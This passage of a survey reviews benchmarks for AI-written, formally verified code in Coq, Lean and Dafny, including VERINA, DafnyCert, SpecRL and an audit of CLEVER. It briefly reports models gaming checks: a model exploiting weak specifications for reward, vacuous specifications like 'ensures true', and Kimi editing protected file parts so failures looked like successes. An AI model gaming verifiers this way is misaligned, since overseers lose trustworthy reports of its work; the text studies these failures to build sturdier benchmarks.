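A low score can also result from how researchers run a test. In *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?*, Ryan, Erfan and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models the same 100 theorems from CoqStoq, a dataset of theorems from real projects in Coq (now called Rocq). For each theorem, a model received the part of the file before it and had one attempt of at most 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). A proof counted if it compiled in the original project, used no forbidden assumptions and passed a separate check by Coq's kernel.

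Of the 600 attempts, 21 succeeded. Google's Gemma 4 proved 12 theorems, Meta's Llama 3.3 proved eight and DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite proved one. Qwen 3.5, Mistral Small 3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B proved none. No model proved any of the 23 theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines.

Many of the failures are weak evidence about reasoning. Qwen 3.5 ran out of space in 98 of its 100 attempts. GPT-OSS-20B's failures consisted of 59 truncated responses and 41 syntax errors, and DeepSeek's included 93 syntax errors. Mistral had 60 syntax errors, 28 truncated responses and nine empty ones. Together, these account for 388 of the 579 failures, or about two-thirds. Many of the failures by Llama and Gemma occurred because the proof didn't work with the project's libraries, notation or settings. Ryan and colleagues warn that such failures don't measure logical reasoning alone.

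A zero from Qwen 3.5 therefore mostly shows that it didn't finish an answer within the limit. It may have used the space to reason before writing the proof, or repeated itself. A larger limit would help to show which. Giving DeepSeek the error messages and another attempt would show how many of its 93 syntax errors were easy to correct.

Some of the successful proofs were nontrivial. A fixed script that tried three of Coq's standard automatic tactics proved seven theorems. Together, the models proved 15 different theorems, including 11 that the script had failed to prove. Stronger Coq automation might have proved some of those 11.

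Coding agents can run the proof checker as they work, and their results show how much the set-up and the model matter. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) selected the 100 hardest tasks from CoqStoq. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 proved 46 of them, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6 proved 51, and the paper's own system, IDS, proved 97. These models are much stronger than the ones in the pilot study, so feedback from the checker accounts for only part of the difference.

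### Repairing an answer or starting again

Zhao and colleagues also used AlgoVeri to test whether repairing a failed answer works better than writing a new one. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled between its first answer and the last repair round, and its rate in Verus also kept rising. GPT-OSS-120B made most of its gains in the first three or four rounds and then hardly improved in any language.

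For GPT-OSS-120B, the team compared repair with independent attempts, allowing the same total number of answers for each. For example, 150 answers could be 150 independent attempts or ten repair runs of 15 rounds each. Repair did no better than independent attempts, and long runs often did worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't really use the error messages to refine its answer, but just produces another sample from a longer prompt. A long run could also keep the model tied to a poor first idea, as Yao suspected happened with GPT-5.4 on the BigNum tasks.

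Zhao and colleagues conclude that only the strongest models can correct themselves effectively. However, they compared self-correction with fresh attempts using the same compute only for GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini 3 Flash improved over 15 rounds of self-correction, but 15 fresh attempts would also have raised its score, perhaps by a similar amount. Similarly, GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of competition problems in one attempt and 56% in the AxDafny loop, but Breen and colleagues didn't test 20 attempts without error messages.

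Agarwal and colleagues come closer to isolating the value of error messages. Their system, IDS, writes the program and its proof together in small steps, leaving gaps to fill later and checking each partial version. If it makes no progress, another part of the system proposes helper lemmas or a new design. On 189 Lean tasks from the Verina benchmark, the full system solved 176. Removing the error details, so that the agent learned only whether each version had passed, reduced this to 110. Preventing the system from starting again with a new design reduced it only to 167.

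New designs mattered more on a harder problem, a database copied across several machines that must show related updates in the right order. At first, IDS stored everything on each machine as one large object, and the proof got stuck because it had to cover every entry and message together. IDS then gave each entry its own small table, which split the proof into one simple case per entry. It succeeded in all three runs, but in none when it couldn't start again with a new design, since local repairs help little if the original design makes the proof too hard.

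### Later results

AlgoVeri's Dafny scores have risen considerably since the original tests. Agarwal and colleagues report that Codex with GPT-5.4 solved 51 of the 77 tasks, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 56 and IDS solved 65, counting a task as solved if Dafny accepted the answer. IDS's score is about 50% higher than Gemini 3 Flash's 43 by the same measure. Agarwal and colleagues describe 65 as twice the previous best of 31, but 31 is Gemini 3 Flash's score after the judge's check. They don't mention checking the algorithms in the newer systems' answers, so some of the 65 programs may use simpler algorithms than the ones requested.

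In Lean, a small specialised model did well when it only had to write the proofs. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write programs for AlgoVeri's Lean tasks and checked them by hand. Their 8-billion-parameter model then proved 48 of the 77 programs correct. This result isn't comparable with GPT-5.3 Codex's nine, because Codex had to write both the program and the proof and pass the judge's check.

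To address the problem of invented lemmas, the model states and proves the lemmas it needs instead of relying on the library to contain them. It first splits the theorem into lemmas, and Lean checks that they imply the theorem. A testing tool then tries each lemma on random inputs and discards the whole split if it finds a counterexample. The system favours splits whose lemmas have far fewer logical and program operators than the theorem. In one example, a theorem with 18 operators becomes two lemmas with seven and eight. After these checks, the model tries to prove the lemmas, using Lean's error messages to revise its attempts.

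By October 2026, general-purpose models could also prove much more in Lean. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) ran Anthropic's Fable 5 in EasyProver, a system in which agents can hand parts of a proof to other agents. The system proved or disproved the statement in each of the 189 Verina tasks. The paper doesn't report results on AlgoVeri.

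Ganguly and colleagues then made harder tasks by translating Rust solutions to programming problems into Lean. The translations keep Rust's fixed-width integers and possible failures, so a Lean proof must deal with overflow, much as a Verus proof does. Given 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements about these programs. A perfect score may have been impossible, because the team deliberately asked for some false statements when generating the tasks.

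## VERINA and DafnyCert: testing whether a specification is right

On the VERINA benchmark, EasyProver and IDS started from human-written specifications. In another VERINA task, the model writes the specification itself, and the verifier can't check whether that specification is right.

### Three separate tasks

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 small programming problems. The researchers adapted 108 from two Dafny collections and took the other 81 from students' work in a course on theorem proving. Each problem has an English description, a program, a specification and a set of tests, and at least two of the researchers reviewed it.

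The benchmark scores three tasks separately. In the first, the model writes a program from the description, and Lean runs it on the tests. In the second, it writes a precondition and a postcondition, which the benchmark compares with the reference specification. In the third, it has to prove in Lean that a given program meets a given specification.

VERINA can also combine the tasks. The model writes a program and a specification independently, but has to prove its program correct against the reference specification instead of its own. Otherwise, it could use the same definition as both the program and the specification, which would make the proof trivial.

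### Sound and complete specifications

VERINA calls a specification sound if every program that meets it is correct, and complete if every correct program meets it. A specification that is too weak is therefore unsound. Preconditions and postconditions need separate definitions of soundness and completeness. Let P(x) be the reference precondition for an input x, and Q(x, y) the reference postcondition for x and an output y. P′ and Q′ are the model's versions.

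| | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | P(x) ⇒ P′(x): admits every input it should | P′(x) ⇒ P(x): admits no other inputs |
| Postcondition | P(x) ∧ Q′(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y): allows only right outputs | P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ⇒ Q′(x, y): allows every right output |

The definitions of soundness and completeness for preconditions follow from which programs meet the specification, though they may look backwards. In the array example, the precondition `a.Length > 1` is unsound because it excludes one-element arrays, so a program that gives wrong answers for them can still meet the specification. Having no precondition is incomplete because an empty array has no largest element, so no program could meet the specification. The postcondition in version (d) is unsound because any element satisfies it, but complete because the largest element always does.

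Other papers swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete". *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) calls a specification sound if it raises no false alarms about a correct program, and complete if it catches every wrong program. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also calls a specification sound if the program satisfies it and complete if it allows nothing else, but it compares the specification with an existing program, which may not do what was intended. Below, both words have VERINA's meanings.

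Richter and Wehrheim give an example of a specification that is neither sound nor complete. A Python function should return the largest prime factor of n, and its description assumes that n is greater than 1 and not prime. A language model asked only for a postcondition wrote that the result must be a prime that divides n. This is unsound because it allows 2 as the answer for 12. It is also incomplete because it places no condition on n, and the checking tool CrossHair reported a bug in a correct program when n was 1.

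### Proofs first, then tests

Proving all four implications would show that the model's specification matches the reference. CLEVER, another Lean benchmark from 2025, requires such a proof. VERINA first has a language model attempt one and uses tests if the attempt fails.

A positive test is a permitted input with its correct output. A negative test has either an input that the precondition should exclude or an output that the postcondition should reject. The median problem has five positive tests and 12 negative ones. A precondition counts as sound if it admits the inputs of all the positive tests, and as complete if it excludes the bad inputs. A postcondition counts as sound if it rejects the wrong outputs, and as complete if it accepts the right ones.

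For example, one problem is to remove the element at position `k` from an array `s`. Positions start at 0, so the right precondition is `k < s.size`. For an array of five elements, a positive test with `k` = 4 shows that `k < s.size - 1` is unsound, and a negative test with `k` = 5 shows that `k < s.size + 1` is incomplete.

Lean can often compute the result of such a check directly. If it can't, usually because the specification contains a "for all" or "there exists", a testing tool tries up to 1,000 random values. A counterexample shows that the property fails. If the tests find none, VERINA records that the property might hold and treats this as a pass. If neither method reaches a result, the verdict is "unknown". VERINA also runs the same procedure on the opposite claim, in case that one is easier to decide. It reports the remaining unknowns as a margin of error, which runs from the score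 if they all failed to the score if they all passed.

A sensible specification can easily get an "unknown" result. For the longest increasing subsequence, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a postcondition with a condition on all lists of integers, which testing random lists can't settle. AlgoVeri's specification of the same problem also contains a "for all" claim. Ye and colleagues found that more capable models often write more complicated specifications and so get more unknowns. The test may therefore become less informative as models improve, unless the provers improve too.

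In the first experiments, the two provers, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, could prove fewer than 4% of the specifications sound and complete, whereas 51% of o4-mini's specifications and 42% of Sonnet 3.7's passed the tests. Ye and colleagues read 20 specifications that had passed the tests but had not been proved, and judged all 20 correct. This is good but limited evidence, because if one in ten such specifications were wrong, a sample of 20 would still contain no errors about one time in eight.

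### First scores and faulty references

OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had the best first scores among general-purpose models. With one attempt per task, it wrote correct programs for 72.6% of the problems and sound and complete specifications for 52.3%, but completed only 4.9% of the proofs.

| o3's answers | Did not compile | Failed a test | Unknown | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 25.8% | 1.6% | – | 72.6% |
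| Precondition, sound | 6.2% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 88.7% |
| Precondition, complete | 6.2% | 9.6% | 2.1% | 82.0% |
| Postcondition, sound | 23.1% | 1.8% | 14.9% | 60.2% |
| Postcondition, complete | 23.1% | 2.3% | 17.5% | 57.1% |

Almost every program that compiled was correct. The tests found few postconditions wrong, while far more failed to compile or remained undecided. The 52.3% is therefore weak evidence that o3 misunderstood the requests and much stronger evidence that it hadn't mastered Lean. Preconditions are the exception, because almost 10% allowed inputs that the reference excludes. The instruction to make preconditions "as permissive as possible" may have encouraged this.

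Some of the mistakes in meaning were subtle. In one problem, two numbers are stored as lists of digits with the lowest digit first, and the program returns their sum in the same form. o4-mini's postcondition required the right total and valid digits but did not forbid leading zeros, so it accepted [2, 1, 0] as well as [2, 1] for 12. In another problem, the program should return the smallest single-digit prime factor of n. When n is zero, the reference requires 0 as a special case, but o4-mini's postcondition required 2, which does divide zero. The postcondition was therefore both unsound and incomplete relative to the reference.

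Giving models a correct program hardly helped them write its specification. For example, o4-mini scored 51.0% without the reference program and 50.6% with it. But giving models a reference specification consistently helped them write the program. Ye and colleagues wrote the specifications so that they couldn't be used directly as code, and take the improvement as evidence that the models understood the specifications.

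Goedel-Prover-V2 completed 11.2% of the proofs in one attempt, and 64 rounds of repair raised the best result to 20.1%. Harmonic's proving system, Aristotle, has since scored 96.8%, according to the company's *Aristotle Learns to Code*. Shanker (2025), in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, a forum post on behalf of the company, explains that this score includes 160 of the 189 statements that Aristotle proved and another 23 that it disproved by finding counterexamples.

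A disproof means that the reference program violates the reference specification for some permitted input, so at least one of the two is wrong. This was true of 12% of the tasks, so a system that only looked for proofs could have scored at most 88%. Ye and colleagues had run every reference program and specification on tests that covered every line of code, but they had written proofs for only 46 tasks. Shanker doesn't say how many of the faults were in the specifications. Faulty specifications would also distort the specification scores, since a model could lose marks for writing the right one.

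### Mutation testing

VERINA creates its negative tests by changing right answers into wrong ones. Mutation testing usually alters the program instead. A tool generates many versions of a correct program, called mutants, each with one small change, and the verifier checks each mutant against the original specification. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the verifier rejects.

The following table lists five changes to the program in version (e) of the array example. It compares each changed program with the specifications of versions (d) and (e), leaving aside the loop invariants for now.

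| Change | What the mutant returns | Specification (d) | Specification (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] < m` | The smallest element | Accepts | Rejects |
| Delete `m := a[i]` | The first element | Accepts | Rejects |
| `m := a[0]` becomes `m := 0` | 0 for an array holding only 5 | Rejects | Rejects |
| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] >= m` | The largest element | Accepts | Accepts |
| `i := 1` becomes `i := 0` | The largest element | Accepts | Accepts |

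The weak specification (d) scores 20% and the full specification (e) scores 60%. But (e) should accept the last two mutants, because they still return the right answer. One replaces the current maximum with an equal value, and the other compares the first element with itself. Without these two equivalent mutants, (d) scores 33% and (e) scores 100%.

No method can recognize every equivalent mutant. One remedy is to run the mutants on tests and keep only those that fail at least one, since these certainly behave differently from the original. Richter and Wehrheim ask ChatGPT to write the program from its description and use as mutants the attempts that behave differently from the reference. These mutants contain mistakes that a programmer might make, whereas changing a symbol at random may not produce such mistakes.

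Loop invariants cause another problem because a mutant normally keeps those of the original program. The last mutant in the table returns the right answer but breaks the invariant `1 <= i`, so Dafny would reject it. Dafny can also reject a wrong mutant because of an invariant, even though the postcondition would have allowed the mutant's result. The mutation score then makes the postcondition look stronger than it is.

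*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) presents a tool that makes 40 kinds of change to Dafny programs, ten of them based on bug fixes in public Dafny projects. The tool produced 118,458 mutants from 794 programs, 743 of them from DafnyBench. Among the mutants that compiled and on which Dafny reached a verdict, an average of 82% per program failed verification against the program's specification.

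Dafny accepted 30,459 mutants, including 11,035 that changed a method with postconditions. These were too many to read, so the researchers picked 24 files at random and examined the 284 accepted mutants in methods with postconditions, which took one person eight hours. Of these, 157 were equivalent to the original and 77 exposed a weakness, and the researchers couldn't classify the other 50. The weaknesses were in five specifications, each in a different program. About a fifth of the examined files therefore had a weak specification, so the other 770 probably contain many more.

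All five programs are in DafnyBench, and a language model wrote four of them. One of the four is supposed to return the elements that two arrays share. Its postcondition requires everything in the result to occur in both arrays, but doesn't require every shared element to be in the result. Deleting the lines that add elements makes the program always return an empty list, and Dafny still accepts it. The fifth program inserts a value into a search tree. Its specification requires the result to be a valid search tree but not to contain the new value, so returning the tree unchanged would satisfy it.

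### Certificates of strength and weakness

A surviving mutant may simply be equivalent to the original, and a perfect mutation score may mean only that the tool didn't try the right change. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, therefore replace the score with a certificate that Dafny can check. For similar reasons, they regard the completeness rates other researchers compute for Java specifications as estimates. They also point out the limits of methods that depend on tests, such as Verus-SpecGym (2026), which checks agents' Verus specifications against human-written test cases that may be incomplete.

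Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. DafnyCert certifies a specification as weak only if there is a second program that also verifies against it and an input for which the two programs give different results. Equivalent mutants can't be mistaken for evidence of weakness, because no such input exists for them.

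In one example, a method should compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the result not be negative, yet the benchmark that supplied the task had labelled the specification strong. DafnyCert replaced the whole method with `result := 0`, which verified. It then ran both versions on a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, and the original returned 462 while the replacement returned 0.

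To certify strength, DafnyCert asks Dafny to prove the following claim for every x, y₁ and y₂:

P(x) ∧ Q(x, y₁) ∧ Q(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂.

It does this with a small extra method that calls the original method twice on the same input and states that the results are equal. Dafny reasons about the result of a call using only the called method's specification, so it can prove the statement only if the specification allows just one result for each input. Debian's lemma that any two values meeting the conditions for a maximum are equal expresses the same property for one specification.

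A separate validator then confirms that the certificate leaves the original code and specification unchanged, searches it for bypasses and runs Dafny again. It also adds the false claim `assert false` to certificates of strength. If Dafny can prove this claim, the precondition is contradictory and the specification appears strong only because it permits no input. This check can miss contradictions, so a certificate of strength still assumes that at least one permitted input exists.

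The team applied DafnyCert to 3,910 methods from two sets of Dafny programs, 3,692 from VeriEquivBench and 218 from Dafny-Synthesis. It certified 91.3% of them automatically. The researchers completed four of the remaining 340 by hand, and a Claude Code agent running Claude Sonnet 5 completed the other 336 for about $90. The agent's certificates passed the same validator, so nobody has to trust the agent itself. Of the specifications, 587 were strong and 3,323 were weak.

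VeriEquivBench's high total is unsurprising because it includes many specifications labelled weak, but among its files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70%) were also weak. A language model had produced these specifications, and the labels recorded which step of the process each came from. People labelled the specifications in Dafny-Synthesis, and did so much more accurately. The published counts imply that 19 of the 185 specifications they labelled strong (10%) were weak.

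Most of the weaknesses were severe. In a sample of 431 weak specifications from VeriEquivBench, DafnyCert could expose 69% using only one kind of mutant, which replaces the program with code that returns default values.

The results also show that mutation scores can be unreliable in difficult cases. DafnyCert had computed a score for 324 of the methods it failed to certify, and 72 of these turned out to have strong specifications. Equivalent mutants kept 61 of the 72 below 100%, while 21 weak specifications reached 100%. Counting a specification as strong only when it rejects every mutant gives a correlation of 0.10 with the certified verdicts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A threshold of 83% would have raised the correlation to 0.70, but the researchers could find that threshold only because they already had the right verdicts.

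A strong specification can still be the wrong one. If the request is for the largest element but the specification describes the smallest, DafnyCert would still certify the specification as strong because it allows only one output. The researchers found a specification in Dafny-Synthesis that determined a single result, but not the one in the description. A weak specification can also be faithful if the request allows several answers. For example, if the largest element of an array appears twice, a method that returns its position may return either one, and the specification should permit both. DafnyCert's verdict is therefore definite, but it shows only whether the specification determines a single output, not whether it matches the request.

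### Rewarding stronger specifications

Tan's model learned to exploit weak specifications when its main reward came from the verifier's result. A model that writes the specification itself could do so even more easily, because any program meets the postcondition `ensures true`. Huang and colleagues designed SpecRL to prevent this. The model receives a Dafny program with its specification and proof hints removed, and must write both.

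Before training, a language model suggests inputs for each program, and running the program on them gives the outputs. The language model then suggests wrong outputs that a weak specification might allow. The method assumes the program is right. If the program has a bug, its buggy output counts as correct, and a specification of the intended behaviour would fail to verify.

The reward has four parts:

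reward = 0.05 (usable answer) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (verifies) + 0.50 × (share of wrong outputs rejected).

An answer must earn each part of the reward before it can earn the next. In the paper's example, a program returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The four wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3 for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for an empty array. A specification that covers only non-empty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects only the 3, so its reward is 0.625 if it verifies. Another specification, which also requires the result to occur in the array unless the array is empty, rejects all but the 99 and earns 0.875. The two would have earned the same reward if it depended only on whether they verified.

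Even with this reward, `ensures true` would earn 0.50, because it verifies but rejects nothing. A serious specification that compiled but didn't verify would earn only 0.20. A model that rarely wrote a verified specification could therefore earn more by writing empty ones. SpecRL gives zero reward to vacuous specifications, such as `ensures true` and `requires false`, and to answers that change the program or use `assume`. Huang and colleagues didn't train a model without this penalty, so its separate effect is unknown.

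They trained four small Qwen2.5 models and tested them mainly on 232 programs translated from contest problems. For comparison, they also trained the models with a reward that replaced the share of wrong outputs with a single test of whether Dafny could prove that the new specification implied the reference. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results with eight attempts per program.

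| Training | Programs verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| Reward based on the reference | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| SpecRL | 16.8% | 27.0% |

Huang and colleagues report relative gains of 50% and 26% for SpecRL, both less than six percentage points in absolute terms. With a single attempt, the trained model verified 10.4% of the programs and rejected 24.3% of the wrong outputs. GPT-5.1, a much larger model from late 2025, verified 11.1% and rejected 19.6%.

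Stronger specifications probably also helped more programs verify. When one method calls another, Dafny relies on the called method's specification, so a weak one can keep the caller from verifying.

Each part of the reward was useful. When the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, its specifications became weaker. When they trained it without the reward for verifying, its specifications rejected more wrong outputs than those of any other version. But Dafny verified fewer of its programs than before reinforcement learning, because the model had learned to write demanding specifications that Dafny couldn't prove.

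One method in the paper searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false. The reference specification required a matching item to exist whenever the answer was true, but did not restrict when the answer could be false. It rejected two of eight wrong outputs. The model trained against such references added that the answer must be true if the first item matched, and its specification rejected five. Because this specification was already stronger than the reference, it earned the full reward, and the model had no incentive to cover the rest of the list. The model trained with SpecRL wrote that the answer is true exactly when some item matches, a specification that rejected all eight.

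## CLEVER: proving that two specifications are equivalent

CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, requires the model to prove that its specification is equivalent to the reference. A specification without such a proof scores nothing, even if it is correct. VERINA instead uses tests when its provers can't determine whether a specification matches the reference.

Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, adapted 161 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises that has been public since 2021. Each problem has four stages:

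1. The model reads an English description and writes a specification in Lean, without seeing the reference.
2. It receives the reference and proves that the two specifications are equivalent.
3. It writes a program.
4. It proves that the program meets the reference.

A problem counts as solved end to end only if Lean accepts both proofs. The last stage uses the reference specification, so a mistake in the model's own doesn't affect the test of its program.

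To state the equivalence, let P(f, x) mean that program f meets the reference specification on input x, and let Q(f, x) mean the same for the model's specification. The model has to prove this for every program f:

(P(f, x) for every x) ⇔ (Q(f, x) for every x).

Two specifications are equivalent when the same programs are correct under both. Problem 53, for example, is to add two integers. The reference specification is deliberately roundabout and requires `result - x - y = 0`, while a model wrote that the result equals `x + y`. The proof only has to rearrange one equation into the other.

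Thakur and colleagues wrote the references by hand, spending about 25 minutes on each and another 15 on review. They avoided specifications that Lean can evaluate directly, because a model can copy these into its program. In problem 72, a function should return true exactly when a list is a palindrome and its sum is at most `w`. When the specification stated this as a single formula, GPT-4o used the formula as the program, and the proof was trivial. The team therefore split the formula into four conditions. If the result is true, the list must be a palindrome and its sum must be at most `w`. If the list is not a palindrome or its sum exceeds `w`, the result must be false. GPT-4o then wrote its own program, but its proof failed.

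### One problem in 161

The first tests, in 2025, covered GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. Two of the models also ran with COPRA, an agent that searches for Lean proofs step by step. Each system had ten minutes for all four stages of a problem and could retry a stage until Lean accepted the result.

Between 71% and 87% of the systems' specifications compiled, but no system proved more than three of them equivalent to the reference. Claude 3.7 with COPRA produced the most verified programs, 14. No system solved more than one problem end to end, and that problem was always the addition of two integers. The official *CLEVER Leaderboard* still lists 1 of 161 problems as the best result, though it includes no model from 2026.

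Successful proofs of equivalence averaged between 16 and 38 lines, depending on the system, compared with 6 to 14 lines for proofs about programs. Which proof was easier varied from problem to problem, so a system that managed one often failed the other.

An equivalence proof can fail because the model's specification is wrong, the proof is too hard for the model, or the reference specification is wrong. The 2025 scores don't distinguish between these causes, so three proofs in 161 don't establish that models couldn't express a simple request formally.

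### An audit with three agents

CLEVER calls this equivalence "isomorphism". In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) reran all 161 problems with three coding agents: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The agents could run Lean and search mathlib. They had one attempt at each stage, with a time limit of one hour, or four for Kimi because its server was slower.

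An agent that couldn't prove an equivalence had to report that it had failed to find a proof, that at least one specification was wrong, or that both were defensible readings of the description. Each of the last two verdicts required an argument, such as a counterexample.

In early runs, Kimi often changed parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem, and this made some of its failures look like successes. Sosso and colleagues added a check that restored the original text.

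The audit found 80 faulty reference specifications, half of the benchmark. It also found four problems that are impossible to solve as stated and 13 whose descriptions can reasonably be read differently from the reference. (Problem 39 has a faulty specification and is unsolvable, and problem 32 is unsolvable and open to two readings.) The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings and is correcting the benchmark.

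The verdicts on the references came from Claude's runs, but the other two models' results largely matched them. Of the 81 flawed entries, including one problem with a faulty helper definition, GPT-5.4 or Kimi independently flagged the reference as faulty in 77. GPT-5.4 also flagged eight references that the audit treats as sound.

| Fault in the reference | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "And" in place of "if … then" | 15 | No program can compute 2ⁿ modulo p, because p might be 0 |
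| Missing parentheses | 12 | A triangle can have any area unless its base is 0 |
| A "for all" claim over the wrong cases | 7 | A search for strings containing "a" can return nothing |
| Natural-number arithmetic, where 3 − 5 is 0 | 4 | A running count can go down |
| Default values outside a list or string | 4 | An empty string starts with the vowel "A" |
| Other problems in expressing the idea in Lean | 8 | A list of the distinct elements can be empty |
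| Wrong meaning | 21 | A cipher shifts letters in the wrong direction |
| A condition missing, superfluous or wrong in a special case | 14 | Putting 4 between the elements of [1] can give [1, 4] |

The numbers add up to 85 rather than 80 because five specifications have two kinds of fault. In 48 of the 80, the cause was at least partly a mistake in writing Lean, and the author may well have understood the problem. The fault in the list of distinct elements is the one a model exploited in the vericoding benchmark.

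Problem 72, the palindrome test, is among the 80. A program that always returns false meets all four conditions in its specification, because none of them ever requires the result to be true. The last two conditions only restate the first two. Problem 72 is one of only four problems for which CLEVER includes a complete correctness proof. The proof is valid, but it couldn't have exposed the fault, because a correct program also meets a specification that is too weak.

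Two of the four unsolvable problems depend on conjectures. Problem 39 requires a program that returns the n-th prime Fibonacci number for every n, but nobody has proved that infinitely many such numbers exist. CLEVER acknowledges this in the problem's description. Problem 123 depends on the Collatz conjecture. Problem 160 evaluates arithmetic expressions, and its helper definition produces no value for division by zero, which the rest of the specification can't handle.

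The fourth, problem 32, is to find a root of a polynomial, and the answer must be a rational number. Some polynomials, such as x³ + 2, have a real root but no rational one, so the reference specification accepts any number that brings the polynomial within a millionth of zero. The problem description doesn't mention approximation, so the agents wrote specifications that required an exact root, which no program can always supply. The benchmark's own program for this problem was also wrong. It used Newton's method, whose successive guesses can alternate between 0 and 1 forever on x³ − 2x + 2.

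### "And" in place of "if … then"

Problem 49 asks for the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by p. Its entry in the *CLEVER* dataset amounts to this:

```lean
0 < p ∧ result < p ∧ ∃ k, p * k + result = 2 ^ n
```

The second and third conditions define the remainder correctly. For n = 3 and p = 5, the result must be 3, because 5 × 1 + 3 = 8. The mistake is in the first condition, which was meant as an assumption that p is positive. Because `∧` means "and", it is instead a requirement that the program must meet. When p is 0, the condition is false whatever the program returns. The correctness theorem covers every natural number, including 0, so no program can satisfy the specification.

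Replacing the first `∧` with `→` turns the condition into an assumption:

```lean
0 < p → result < p ∧ ∃ k, p * k + result = 2 ^ n
```

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so every result is now acceptable at p = 0, and the acceptable results for positive p are unchanged. The dataset's specification for the largest element of a list has the right form. It begins with `l.length > 0 →` and then states the same two conditions as version (e) of the array example.

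A model that writes the corrected specification for problem 49 fails the equivalence test even though its answer is right. The usual remainder program satisfies the model's specification but not the reference, so the two are not equivalent and no proof of equivalence exists.

The same kind of slip can also make a specification too weak. The reference for the area of a triangle with base `a` and height `h` is roughly:

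```lean
a = 0 → result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 * result / a = h)
```

The author meant two separate rules, one for a base of zero and one for every other base. But Lean groups everything after the first arrow together, so the second rule applies only when `a` is zero, where it has no effect. A program that always returns 0 therefore satisfies this specification, even though the correct result for a base of 5 and a height of 3 is 7.5. Parentheses around `a = 0 → result = 0` would fix the specification.

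### When neither specification can be met

CLEVER's equivalence theorem compares the set of programs that meet one specification on all inputs with the set that meets the other. This is a weakness when no program meets either specification, because both sets are then empty and the theorem holds even if the specifications have different requirements.

Suppose specification P states that a list is non-empty *and* the result is its largest element, while Q states that the list is non-empty *and* the result is its smallest. Both contain the mistake in problem 49. On the empty list, they are false for every program, so for any program f, "P(f, x) for every x" and "Q(f, x) for every x" are both false. Two false statements are equivalent, so the theorem is true, and a model could prove the specifications equivalent even though one requires the largest element and the other the smallest.

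The easiest answer to problem 49 is therefore a contradiction. A model could write `False` as its specification and use p = 0 to prove the equivalence in a few lines. Sosso and colleagues found no deliberate use of this trick, but Claude proved two vacuous equivalences, for problem 160 and for problem 67, whose reference fails to exclude malformed input. Such a proof can raise a model's score for specifications but not its end-to-end score, because no program could then meet the reference in the last stage.

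One repair is to compare the specifications separately on each input. The model would then have to prove, for every program f and every input x:

P(f, x) ⇔ Q(f, x).

For the list [3, 7] and a program that returns 7, the "largest" specification is true and the "smallest" one is false, so the pointwise theorem fails, as it should. The result on the empty list no longer affects the comparison on other inputs.

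The pointwise theorem can be too strict when a specification relates a program's results on different inputs. One of CLEVER's practice problems is the absolute value, and its reference requires, among other things, that f(−x) equal f(x). A model could instead define the result directly as x or −x, depending on the sign of x. The two specifications allow the same programs, but a program that is right for 3 and wrong for −3 meets the direct specification at x = 3 and fails the reference there, because f(−3) differs from f(3). The pointwise theorem is therefore false, and a correct specification would be marked wrong.

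The other repair that Sosso and colleagues suggest avoids this difficulty. It keeps the original theorem but also requires, for each specification, a program that provably meets it, which shows that neither is impossible to meet. For ordinary specifications, where each condition concerns one input and its output, this is as strong as the pointwise theorem. If a program meets both specifications, we can change its answer on one input to any other answer the first allows, and it will still meet the first. By the theorem it then also meets the second, so the second must allow the new answer too.

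Neither repair helps if the reference is wrong but possible to satisfy. GPT-5.4 twice wrote a specification with the same mistake as the reference, and Kimi did so once. Their equivalence proofs were sound and would remain so under either repair.

### Two readings of one request

Even a sound reference specification may not be the only correct one. In Problem 30, the task is to "return only positive numbers in the list". The reference requires each positive number to appear the right number of times but allows any order, so for [−1, 2, −4, 5, 6] it accepts [6, 5, 2]. The agents' specifications required the original order. Both readings fit the sentence, although most programmers would probably expect the order to stay the same, and GPT-5.4 called the reference wrong. All three models agreed that there were two defensible readings in only eight of the 13 disputed problems, so it is not always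 clear whether a disagreement reflects a fault or a different reading.

More than half of the differences concerned unusual inputs. In Problem 0, for example, the program must decide whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given threshold. The reference specification allows either answer for a list with fewer than two numbers, while Claude's requires "false". Claude's specification is stronger and arguably more useful, but it isn't equivalent to the reference.

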